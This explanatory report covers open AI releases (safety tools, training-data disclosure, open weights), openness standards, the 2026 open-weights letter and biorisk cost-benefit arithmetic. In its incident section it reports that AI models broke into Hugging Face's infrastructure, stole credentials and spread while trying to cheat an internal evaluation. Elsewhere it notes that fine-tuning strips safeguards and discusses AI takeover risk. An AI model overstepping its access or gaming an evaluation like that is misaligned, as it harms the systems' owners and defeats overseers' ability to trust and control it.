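# Open-source AI safety tools, training-data disclosure and open model weights: shared knowledge, lower costs and the risk of misuse

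## What developers can publish, and what each release lets others do

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The company or institute that builds one can keep everything about it private, or it can publish the software it uses to test and guard the model, information about the text the model learned from, or the model's weights. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

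People call all of these releases "open", but each lets outsiders do very different things, and a developer can make any one without the others. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much developers should publish. Supporters of openness say it saves others from repeating work and lets outsiders check developers' claims. Critics reply that nobody can recall published weights, and that some people will use them to do harm.

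### From web pages to a working model

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, released the Olmo 3 family of models in November 2025 and published almost all of the development process, which makes Olmo 3 a convenient example to follow. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe starting with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They removed spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive pages and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

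Academic papers and other PDFs came from a separate crawl. To check them for personal information, the team had one AI model scan the first page of each file for details such as government ID numbers, and a second model identify the type of document. The team kept files containing personal information only if documents of that type are meant for the public. It could therefore keep a conference paper that names its authors' employers, but not a bank statement with the same details. This check removed 4.9% of the PDFs left after the earlier steps. A model's data provenance is the record of choices like these, together with the origin and licence of each source.

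The developer then pretrains the model. Training software compares the model's guess at the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, also called parameters, and was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. The team then trained it for a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and reasoning. Other AI models had written much of that text, including some reasoning traces from Google's Gemini.

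Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. It does not require access to the other model's weights, so others can reproduce some of a model's skill even if its developer publishes nothing. Licences sometimes restrict distillation. Ettinger and colleagues used a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write a substitute for one mathematics dataset because Meta's Llama models had produced the original, which came with extra restrictions.

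At this point the model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers can change its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Ai2 used examples of good answers, then pairs of a better and a worse answer, then reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for answers that score well, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem.

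Building the base model took over 90% of the computing power. Fine-tuning took about nine of the 56 days that the 32-billion-weight reasoning model needed on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million, excluding most of the research behind it. Someone who downloads the weights therefore gets the base model, the most expensive part, for free and can redo the cheaper fine-tuning to suit their own purposes.

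Developers also run evaluations, which are repeatable tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 in areas including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They also wrote software to remove test questions from the training data, because a model trained on the answers will score too well. Safety evaluations work the same way but test for harmful or unwanted behaviour. A safety toolkit is software, models or test sets that help people find, measure or block such behaviour.

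### Safeguards inside the model and around it

A deployed model is usually one component of a larger system. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* describes an AI agent as models combined with guardrails that limit what the agent can do and a "harness" that lets it observe its surroundings and act.

Safeguards are measures that aim to stop harmful use. Some are part of the model's weights, as when the developer fine-tunes the model to decline certain requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model. A guard model, for instance, is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed under a policy, so that the surrounding software can block what isn't allowed. Outside safeguards also include staff who investigate suspicious accounts and identity checks on customers.

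The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service the developer controls. This developer can use both sorts of safeguard. It can filter requests, ban a user, or fix a fault once for everybody. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, a report on a meeting of more than 45 AI experts, note that most closed models come with some safety measures of this kind, such as content filters. People who build on a downloaded model have to find and add their own.

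A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over every copy that runs outside its own service. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says the developer can no longer restrict access to those copies, watch for abuse or roll a release back. The paper was written on behalf of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that itself publishes weights. The developer can still issue corrections, but they help only where the people running the copies choose to install them. The published weights include the safeguards built into the model, but not those that run around it on the developer's servers. Users can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, and Tse and colleagues add that ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes someone who has the weights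 to undo a safeguard or restore a capability that the developer removed.

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer may have no practical way to enforce it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose published models were allegedly used in Chinese military work although the licence prohibited it.

The contrast between closed and open models is a little less sharp in practice. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the developer of a closed model has only a limited view of what its customers do with it. They also point out that running and fine-tuning the largest published models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which for now limits who can misuse them. And a developer that publishes weights may still run its own service, where it can apply filters and refuse users.

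### The three releases compared

| Release | What an outsider can then do | What stays hidden | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tools | Run the same tests or filters on other models, read the code and adapt it | The developer's own model and training data | Only in part: it can issue a corrected version, but old copies remain |
| Information about training data | Judge where the data came from; with the data itself, search it, trace a model's behaviour to it and train on it | The weights; with a summary alone, the individual documents too | No, although a list of web links loses value as pages disappear |
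| Weights | Run, study, fine-tune and pass on the model | Training data, training code and earlier versions of the model, unless the developer adds them | No |

A safety tool and the model it is used with need not both be open. François and colleagues mention PAPILLON, an open tool that uses a small model on the user's own machine to strip private details from questions before they go to a closed model. A developer using an open model can also pay for a closed moderation service, such as the one from the French company Mistral. Safety tools and model weights can overlap as categories, because publishing a guard model means publishing its weights.

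Developers can publish anything from a paragraph naming a few sources of training data to the complete dataset. The complete dataset lets outsiders investigate why a model behaves as it does. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used Ai2's published data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes. Without the data, even simple questions can be hard to settle. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments on open-weight models in which meaningless rewards improved test scores as much as real ones did. The test questions may have been in the models' training data, but outsiders have trouble checking.

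When a developer publishes a model's weights, a researcher can examine its internal calculations, a hospital can run it without sending records to another company, and a criminal can fine-tune it as freely as anyone else. But the weights contain no readable account of how the model was developed. Ai2 complains that researchers often have only the final weights, without the data, code and intermediate versions that would help them understand that process.

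Developers cannot recall weights once they publish them, so much of the argument about publishing concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. A model that could do serious harm may add little risk if an equally capable one is already free to download. Some developers may prefer a staged release, in which they give a few vetted users access first and publish the weights later if test results are acceptable.

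### Why most "open source" models are only open-weight

Three recent models differ in how much their developers have published. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, whether or not its data and code are public. TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (November 2026) that Moonshot had put the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and documentation. The newest is Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release includes five small models and 1,707 intermediate versions saved during training, along with the data, code and test results.

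Kimi and Olmicro are both commonly called "open source". People's Daily, in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), explained that for AI models the phrase mainly means open weights, unlike in traditional software. There it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code, the text that programmers write. Weights are a poor equivalent because a person can alter them by fine-tuning but cannot read in them what the developer did. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, consider "open source" a false label for models released with only their weights, and repeat the critics' term for the practice, "openwashing".

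Two standards try to say what the label should require. The first is the Open Source AI Definition from the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software. Under it, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, without asking permission. To make those freedoms usable the developer must supply:

- the weights and other parameters;
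- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system;
- information about the data that is detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The same conditions apply to anyone who wants to call the weights alone "open source". Most open-weight releases don't meet them because the training code and a full account of the data are missing. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists models that volunteers checked while testing the definition. Pythia, OLMo (the forerunner of Olmo 3), Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok failed because of missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both.

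Under the definition, developers must share the training data they legally can, say where to get public or purchasable data, and describe the rest. Some people object that a system is neither transparent nor reproducible unless everyone can get all the data it was trained on. The Open Source Initiative answers that training data does not play the same role for a model as source code does for a program, since people do not necessarily need the data to modify a finished model. It also argues that requiring developers to release all the data would shut open source out of fields such as medicine, where the law often allows a developer to train on data but not to share it.

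The second standard, White and colleagues' Model Openness Framework, grades models instead of passing or failing them. It separates completeness, or how many of the components a developer releases, from openness, or whether the licences let people use those components freely. The word "open" tends to blur the two. LF AI & Data set out the three resulting classes in *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) for the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Each class includes everything in the one below it.

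| Class | What the developer releases | What others can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Weights, the model's architecture, test results and documentation, including a summary of the data | Use, fine-tune and redistribute the model, or build a product on it |
| II, Open Tooling Model | Also the code for training, running and testing, and the test data | Understand the training process and check the claimed test results |
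| I, Open Science Model | Also the training datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate versions and a research paper | Audit the whole process and reproduce a similar model |

Many open-weight models do not reach even Class III, because it requires licences that permit any use. White and colleagues do not call BLOOM, a model from a large research collaboration, open because its licence restricts certain uses. A model can also reach Class III and still fail the Open Source AI Definition, which requires the training code. Class I, the top of the scale, is stricter about data than the definition. A developer who trained a model on confidential patient records could satisfy the definition by describing them in detail, but Class I calls for the datasets themselves.

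## The case for openness: share the work once and let everyone check it

On 24 July 2026, while the US government was considering limits on Chinese models, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. The original signatories, listed in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and NVIDIA itself. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, also lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic did not sign.

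The letter is mostly about model weights. Supporters made a fuller case for shared safety tools at the Columbia Convening in November 2024, which François and colleagues wrote up. Mozilla and Columbia University hosted the meeting. A year earlier, they had organised a statement, signed by more than 1,800 people, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety.

Supporters of openness rely on four arguments for releasing different things, though they often speak of tools, data and weights as if one argument covered them all.

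| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | What developers must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse saves money | Many organisations need the same thing. Adapting a copy costs less than building a new one. | Build it once and share it | Tools, data or weights, depending on the need |
| Many examiners find more faults | Every team overlooks faults. Outsiders will notice some of them, and will report or repair what they notice. | Let anyone examine the system | Tools and weights, plus data if the fault may come from training |
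| Defenders need what attackers have | Attackers use capable AI. Closed services may refuse to help defenders do similar work. | Give defenders capable models they can run themselves | Weights, preferably with security tools |
| Wide access prevents concentration of power | A few companies control the best models. Their customers depend on their prices and decisions. | Make capable models available outside those companies | Weights, and the software for using them |

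Many signatories would profit if policymakers agreed with them. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, and that some of its largest customers are trying to design their own chips. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, and its president told her that Chinese models would put welcome pressure on prices. She suspects that OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, mainly dislikes the idea of the government deciding which models companies may offer.

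None of this makes the arguments wrong, and Mozilla, which is linked to a non-profit foundation, signed too. But it may help explain why the signatories did not call on developers to disclose training data, and why a company could sign without promising to publish any weights of its own.

### Reuse saves money

Suppose n organisations each need a tool that checks a chatbot's answers for dangerous advice. If each builds its own at cost F, together they spend nF. If they share one tool, somebody builds it once at cost F, somebody maintains it at cost M, and each organisation pays A to adapt it, so the total is F + M + nA.

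In an invented example with ten organisations, F is $500,000, M is $300,000 and A is $50,000. Building separately costs 10F, or $5.0 million. Sharing costs F + M + 10A, or $1.3 million, so the group saves $3.7 million.

Sharing is cheaper whenever (n − 1)F is greater than M + nA. In words, the building work that the other organisations avoid must be worth more than the maintenance and adaptation that sharing requires. The saving can vanish in several ways:

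| Illustrative case | Separate tools | Shared tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ten organisations share one tool | $5.0 million | $1.3 million |
| Two organisations share one tool | $1.0 million | $0.9 million |
| Only one organisation ever uses the shared tool | $0.5 million | $0.85 million |
| Ten share one tool, but adapting it costs $420,000 each | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Ten use shared tools, but developers have built six that do the same job | $5.0 million | $5.3 million |

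The last two cases resemble what François and colleagues found in AI safety. Developers had published many tools that duplicated one another and often did not work together. Safety datasets sorted harmful content into different categories, so combining two of them meant relabeling the examples, which can be expensive. Without a standard way to compare filters, developers had to run slow tests of their own. The researchers conclude that the lack of standards slows development and so raises the cost of making a system safe. Publishing more tools won't fix this by itself and could make it worse.

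Sharing a tool can leave the organisation that builds it worse off. In the ten-organisation example, the one that builds, maintains and uses the shared tool spends $850,000, while the other nine spend $50,000 each. The builder would have saved $350,000 by making a private tool instead, or somewhat less after paying for that tool's upkeep. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is concerned about the same problem in ordinary open-source software. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons*, a 2024 post for the agency, Cable and Black urge companies that use shared software to contribute to it, so that it does not become a "tragedy of the commons". Columbia and Mozilla have since launched ROOST, a project that builds and maintains open safety software for others to use.

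Supporters' favourite evidence for reuse is a Harvard Business School study that put the cost of producing the world's open-source software at $4.15 billion and its value at $8.8 trillion. According to heise online's *Harvard study*, the first figure is the cost of writing the programs once (F in the terms used above), and the second is what companies would spend if each had to write its own (nF).

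That comparison overstates the savings from sharing, so the figure in the trillions is best read as an upper limit. It leaves out users' costs of adapting the software and assumes that, without open source, every company would write its own. Many would instead buy from a vendor, which also builds a product once and spreads the cost over its customers. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, calls the study fundamentally flawed and notes that the Linux Foundation, later a signatory of the letter, sponsored it.

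Openness does save work, at least for tools. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* observes that even developers of closed models use a published design, the transformer, and open-source training software. Shared data can also save work, since a team that downloads a cleaned dataset does not have to filter billions of web pages again.

Users who download open model weights avoid the expense of training a model. But a closed developer also trains a model once and spreads the cost over many customers, so open weights save users money only if the developer charges more than it costs to run a downloaded model. The signatories expect organisations to use small, specialised models for routine jobs and pay for the most capable ones only when a problem needs them. How much this saves in practice has to be measured.

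### Many examiners find more faults

The letter opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who rejected the belief that software would improve only if companies tightly controlled the code. Software from that movement now runs most of the internet. When code is public, anyone can find a flaw and propose a fix for others to check. The signatories expect the same of AI, and the Linux Foundation says that transparency has repeatedly proved more secure than obscurity.

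CISA makes a more modest claim. In July 2026 guidance reported by CyberScoop, the agency considers open-source software "no more or less risky than other software". Its advantage is that users can inspect the code instead of relying on the seller's assurances, though this only helps if someone does inspect it.

The analogy fits safety tools best, because they are mostly ordinary software. François and colleagues give the example of a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Outside researchers found that many of the tools used faulty or discredited methods to measure qualities such as fairness. They could find these faults because the catalogue was public, but the faulty tools were already in it.

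Weights are harder to examine than code, but access to them allows some tests that a closed service may not. For example, a filter typically scores each text and blocks those above a threshold. A tester needs the scores to measure how many harmful texts the filter would catch at each threshold and how many harmless ones it would block by mistake, but some closed services return only the final decision. Researchers can also look inside Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope, a set of tools that Google DeepMind published to break the models' internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret.

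However, outsiders don't always need the weights to test a model. Researchers sent comments to Perspective, a Google service that scores them for toxicity, and found that it seemed to block more German text than text in other languages. The Columbia participants wanted more people from different communities to do such testing, because developers may lack local knowledge or have commercial reasons to overlook a problem. That supports giving outsiders more access for testing, which a developer can do without publishing weights.

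The analogy with open-source software is weakest for models whose developers publish the weights but keep the training data private. Cable and Black support open models, but they warn that when the training data is private, users have only a limited ability to find, understand or fix a model's weaknesses. CISA's 2026 guidance goes further, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), and advises organisations that cannot see how a model was trained to treat it as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and take stricter precautions. On this view, most open-weight models do not qualify for the trust that people place in open-source software, and the case for letting many people check the work is also a case for publishing the data.

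How much public checking helps also depends on who runs the model. Cable and Black separate harms that the operator wants, such as a cyberattack, from harms that the operator wants to avoid, such as a security flaw in a power company's system. Public checking helps mainly with the unwanted harms, because the operator has to install the corrections, which a criminal won't do. The Columbia report has a similar limit, since its participants concentrated on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill, and left the most capable attackers for later work.

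### Defenders need what attackers have

The signatories address deliberate misuse, conceding that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace. They say prohibition is the wrong response because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

Supporters found an example that same month. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its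 own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

Hugging Face did not know at the time which model had carried out the attack. Forlini reports that OpenAI later confirmed its own models were responsible and had been trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. This supports the signatories' case, because keeping those models' weights private did not prevent the attack.

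Some supporters have claimed more than the incident shows. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which announced a coalition for sharing security tools, credits GLM-5.2 with helping to "contain the intrusion". Hugging Face says it used the model to work out what had happened. The company stopped the attack by closing the vulnerability, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. The developer of a closed model could have helped by relaxing its filters for vetted security teams, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the log to another company.

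Open weights may not give defenders the same capability as attackers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. An attacker who gets around a closed model's safeguards may therefore have a better model than a defender using open weights.

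The argument draws on an older debate about security tools, such as programs that probe a network for weaknesses, which help attackers as well as defenders. Cable and Black report a general consensus among security specialists that publishing such tools does more good than harm, partly because many attackers will get them anyway. If the same is true of a model, publishing its weights adds little risk and helps defenders a good deal. That assumption becomes less safe the more capable the model is compared with what attackers can already get. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter that broad access seems at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

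Sharing defensive tools is easier to justify. Hugging Face created Safetensors, a file format for model weights that prevents hidden code from running when someone opens the file. It protects people who download models and offers little to an attacker. In its announcement, NVIDIA lists Safetensors among the coalition's contributions and asks policymakers to treat both open models and security tools as defensive assets. But the tools could be worth sharing even if some of the models were not.

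### Wide access prevents concentration of power

A customer of a closed model depends on the company that runs it. The company can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it, and a breach or failure affects every customer at once. The signatories call such companies "single points of failure". Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the same version, even offline, and can hire any suitable cloud provider to run it.

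François and colleagues are concerned about knowledge as well as markets, and want public laboratories and independent researchers to take part in safety work so that a few large companies do not hold most of the expertise and influence. They illustrate the gap in resources by comparing the $67.2 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2023 with a French plan to put €2.5 billion into public AI research. Shared tools and data widen participation as much as shared weights do, since a university may be able to study a model it could never afford to train.

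Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, doubts that open weights alone are enough. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he cites Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the money. Low prices could account for part of that gap, as the letter would predict. But Krikorian thinks power is moving to the harness, which controls what a model can remember and do. He compares users of closed harnesses to farmers who own their tractors while the manufacturer controls the software. A company that runs its assistant on an open-weight model can still be unable to leave a supplier if its records and working habits are tied to that supplier's harness. He therefore advises developers to use open harnesses, store memory in portable formats and keep a second model ready.

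Open weights can also create a new dependence on the few organisations that can afford to train a leading model, any of which may stop publishing. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. He grants that open weights pose special safety problems, but thinks an American ban would leave the rest of the world using Chinese models, which may be less safe. He would rather have the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who publish capable models that meet its safety criteria, and he hopes researchers can develop safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

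## The case for holding back dangerous weights

After critics attacked Anthropic for not signing the July letter, Dario Amodei explained the company's position in a statement published on 27 July 2026. He worries about models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or biological attack, or that might pursue aims their developers never intended, and he wants developers to test for those dangers before release. He does not oppose open weights in general. Some critics of open weights go further and would keep the weights of the most capable models private altogether.

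The argument for caution has four steps:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. Nobody can monitor what people do with copies on their own machines.
3. Some harms, above all biological ones, may be much quicker to cause than to defend against.
4. Publishing a dangerous model by mistake therefore costs more than delaying a harmless one by mistake.

### What Anthropic accepts and what it asks for

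Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He agrees with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban.

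He thinks banning American companies from using Chinese models would address neither of the dangers that worry him. The first is misuse by terrorists and criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The second, which he fears most, is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, whatever it did with the weights of its other models.

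Amodei asks for three other measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smugglers. Amodei believes China cannot build more powerful models than America's without American chips.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Amodei says distillation lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the best American models using far fewer chips.
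- **Mandatory testing.** Developers should test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Only the testing requirement directly affects whether a developer may publish weights. Amodei wants to use test results to decide whether open models are riskier, and he mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make them safer. He says testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

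The blogger Scott Alexander finds this position ambiguous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he points out that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei does not really address what should happen then. A closed developer whose model fails a test can put a filter around it and release it anyway, but an open developer has to remove the dangerous ability from the weights in a way that users cannot easily reverse. If nobody finds a reliable way to do that, a rule that treats all models alike could still stop the leading open releases.

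### Why a mistaken release is hard to put right

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced by two members of Congress, would require large providers to be able to shut a model down in a crisis. Nobody could do that with published weights, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his AI newsletter that the bill in effect exempts them (*AI #179 Part 2*, 2026). Even *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an AI Frontiers essay in favour of open frontier models, concedes that they may be impossible to withdraw if a danger is discovered after release.

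The lack of monitoring makes this worse, because the developer may learn that a release was a mistake only after somebody has done harm. In software, defenders can sometimes repair damage as fast as attackers cause it by sending out a fix. But Amodei fears that in biology, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines.

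He gave the underlying reason in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, observing that biological agents spread on their own, whereas people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment (quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*). In a passage reproduced in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he writes that he would bet against an attack happening as soon as the means become widely available, but sees a serious risk of a major attack once millions of people have had them for a few years, with casualties potentially in the millions.

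Speaking of attackers in general, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in August that defenders may have more resources, but an attacker has to succeed only once, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *"AI godfather" sounds the alarm* (2026). If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

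However, defenders can also act before anyone releases a virus, for instance by having companies that make DNA to order check their customers. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI models also had stronger safeguards and checks on DNA orders were compulsory. The experts therefore expected these measures together to remove most of the added risk. But the AI safeguards included keeping the weights of frontier models closed, so the result does not show that DNA checks alone would be enough.

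### What a delay costs and what it avoids

Suppose a developer waits t months to test a model before publishing its weights. If open weights would bring benefits worth b a month, the delay loses benefits worth bt. If p is the chance that testing reveals a danger, and L is the harm that a release would then have caused, the delay avoids an expected harm of pL. Waiting is worthwhile when pL is greater than bt, which means p must be greater than bt/L.

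In an invented example, b is $2 billion a month and testing takes three months, so the delay costs $6 billion.

| Harm if the model is dangerous (L) | Expected harm avoided if p is 1% | Expected harm avoided if p is 10% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion: publish now | $1 billion: publish now | 60% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion: publish now | $10 billion: wait | 6% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion: wait | $100 billion: wait | 0.6% |

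In the middle row, a mistaken release costs about 17 times as much as a mistaken delay, but that is not enough to justify waiting if danger is rare. If p is 1%, delaying 100 such models costs $600 billion and prevents, on average, one disaster costing $100 billion. L is larger because a release is irreversible, but people still need a rough idea of p to decide whether to wait.

The length of the delay also matters. With p at 5% and L at $100 billion, waiting longer than two and a half months costs more than it is expected to save. So developers can't use this argument to justify endless testing, and a quick test is worth more than a slow one that finds the same dangers.

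Researchers have tried to estimate L for biology. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considers a scenario in which AI systems enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza, and also help attackers plan. Without further precautions, he estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. On average, that increase would cause about 12,000 extra deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage. His 90% range for total expected deaths in this scenario is 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

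In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that publishing the weights of a model that significantly helps amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than keeping the model behind good safeguards. He values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Both his estimate and Righetti's already include the small chance that an attack succeeds, so p in the calculation is only the probability that the model has the dangerous ability.

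Nobody knows p well either. Participants in a January 2026 discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) thought that uncertain biological data and the importance of hands-on skill make AI's contribution hard to measure. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help with laboratory work. When forecasters learned this, their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence about the models developers are now deciding whether to publish.

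A delay prevents harm only if the test finds the danger. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the test catches half of dangerous models, p is 5%. With L at $100 billion, the expected harm avoided then drops from $10 billion to $5 billion, which is less than the $6 billion cost of waiting.

Other developers' releases also reduce L. If open-weight models were four months behind closed ones in biology (the low end of the AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber capabilities), a closed developer that kept its weights private would prevent only about four months of harm before someone else published an equally dangerous model. On Greenblatt's figures, that harm would be $33 billion to $333 billion, and the break-even p in the example would be 18% for the lower figure and 1.8% for the higher. But people may be able to use a model through the developer's own service while testing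 continues. In that case, b is only the extra benefit of having the weights, so less is lost by waiting.

### Critics who would go further

Balakrishnan and McIntyre report in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* that Hinton has called for a ban on open-source releases of big models. He compared such releases to being able to buy "nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", the American chain of electronics shops.

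Mowshowitz argues that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that "nothing can fix this", because users can easily remove any restrictions. If he is right, the case for delay changes, because testing could show that a weak model is harmless but could not make a sufficiently capable one safe to publish. He admits that people can disagree about how capable is too capable, and that the threshold has turned out higher than he expected.

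He also uses the supporters' concern about concentrated power as an argument against release. He expects that if everybody had dangerous weights, governments would respond with much closer surveillance, or worse, so he thinks people would keep more freedom if developers never released them.

Alexander also doubts that open weights can last, but he would wait for a smaller disaster before restricting them. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and he expects governments to react after the first few deaths. He accepts that attacks are so rare that none might happen in between. Even if one did, a ban could stop the next release, but the weights that helped the attacker would remain in circulation. His plan therefore depends on the first dangerous open model being only moderately dangerous.

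Greenblatt disagrees for another reason. Despite his estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, he thinks people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against releases at that level of capability. Outside researchers could use the weights to study how to keep AI under control, and he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk might save more lives than the release would take. He would probably consider releases harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or survive and copy themselves without human help. He also notes that publishing the weights would be much less useful if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

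### Safety tools and the charge of self-interest

The case for holding back weights does not generally extend to safety tools. A program that tests models for bad behaviour usually gives an attacker little help, so L is small and there is rarely reason to delay publication. Anthropic can consistently release Petri, its tool for testing how models behave, while keeping Claude's weights private. A set of test questions containing detailed instructions for making a virus would be an exception.

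Mowshowitz opposes open frontier models but welcomes the coalition that NVIDIA and other companies set up to build tools for defenders. He also supports letting researchers examine a model's internal workings without putting its weights online. He warns against giving selected researchers a download link, as Meta did with its first Llama model, whose weights then leaked.

Anthropic's critics suspect that it uses safety as a cover for protecting its sales. They include David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Bokhari (2026), in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, accuses the company of refusing to embrace openness and competition. Amodei replies that he opposes a ban on Chinese models. He concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says "that has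 never been my goal".

This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants a ban, but it does not remove the suspicion about Anthropic's other proposals. Action against distillation would hinder companies that sell cheaper alternatives to Claude. Critics quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* call distillation a standard part of AI development, and consider Anthropic poorly placed to object after it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic's own models too, though a developer of closed models has more ways to fix one that fails.

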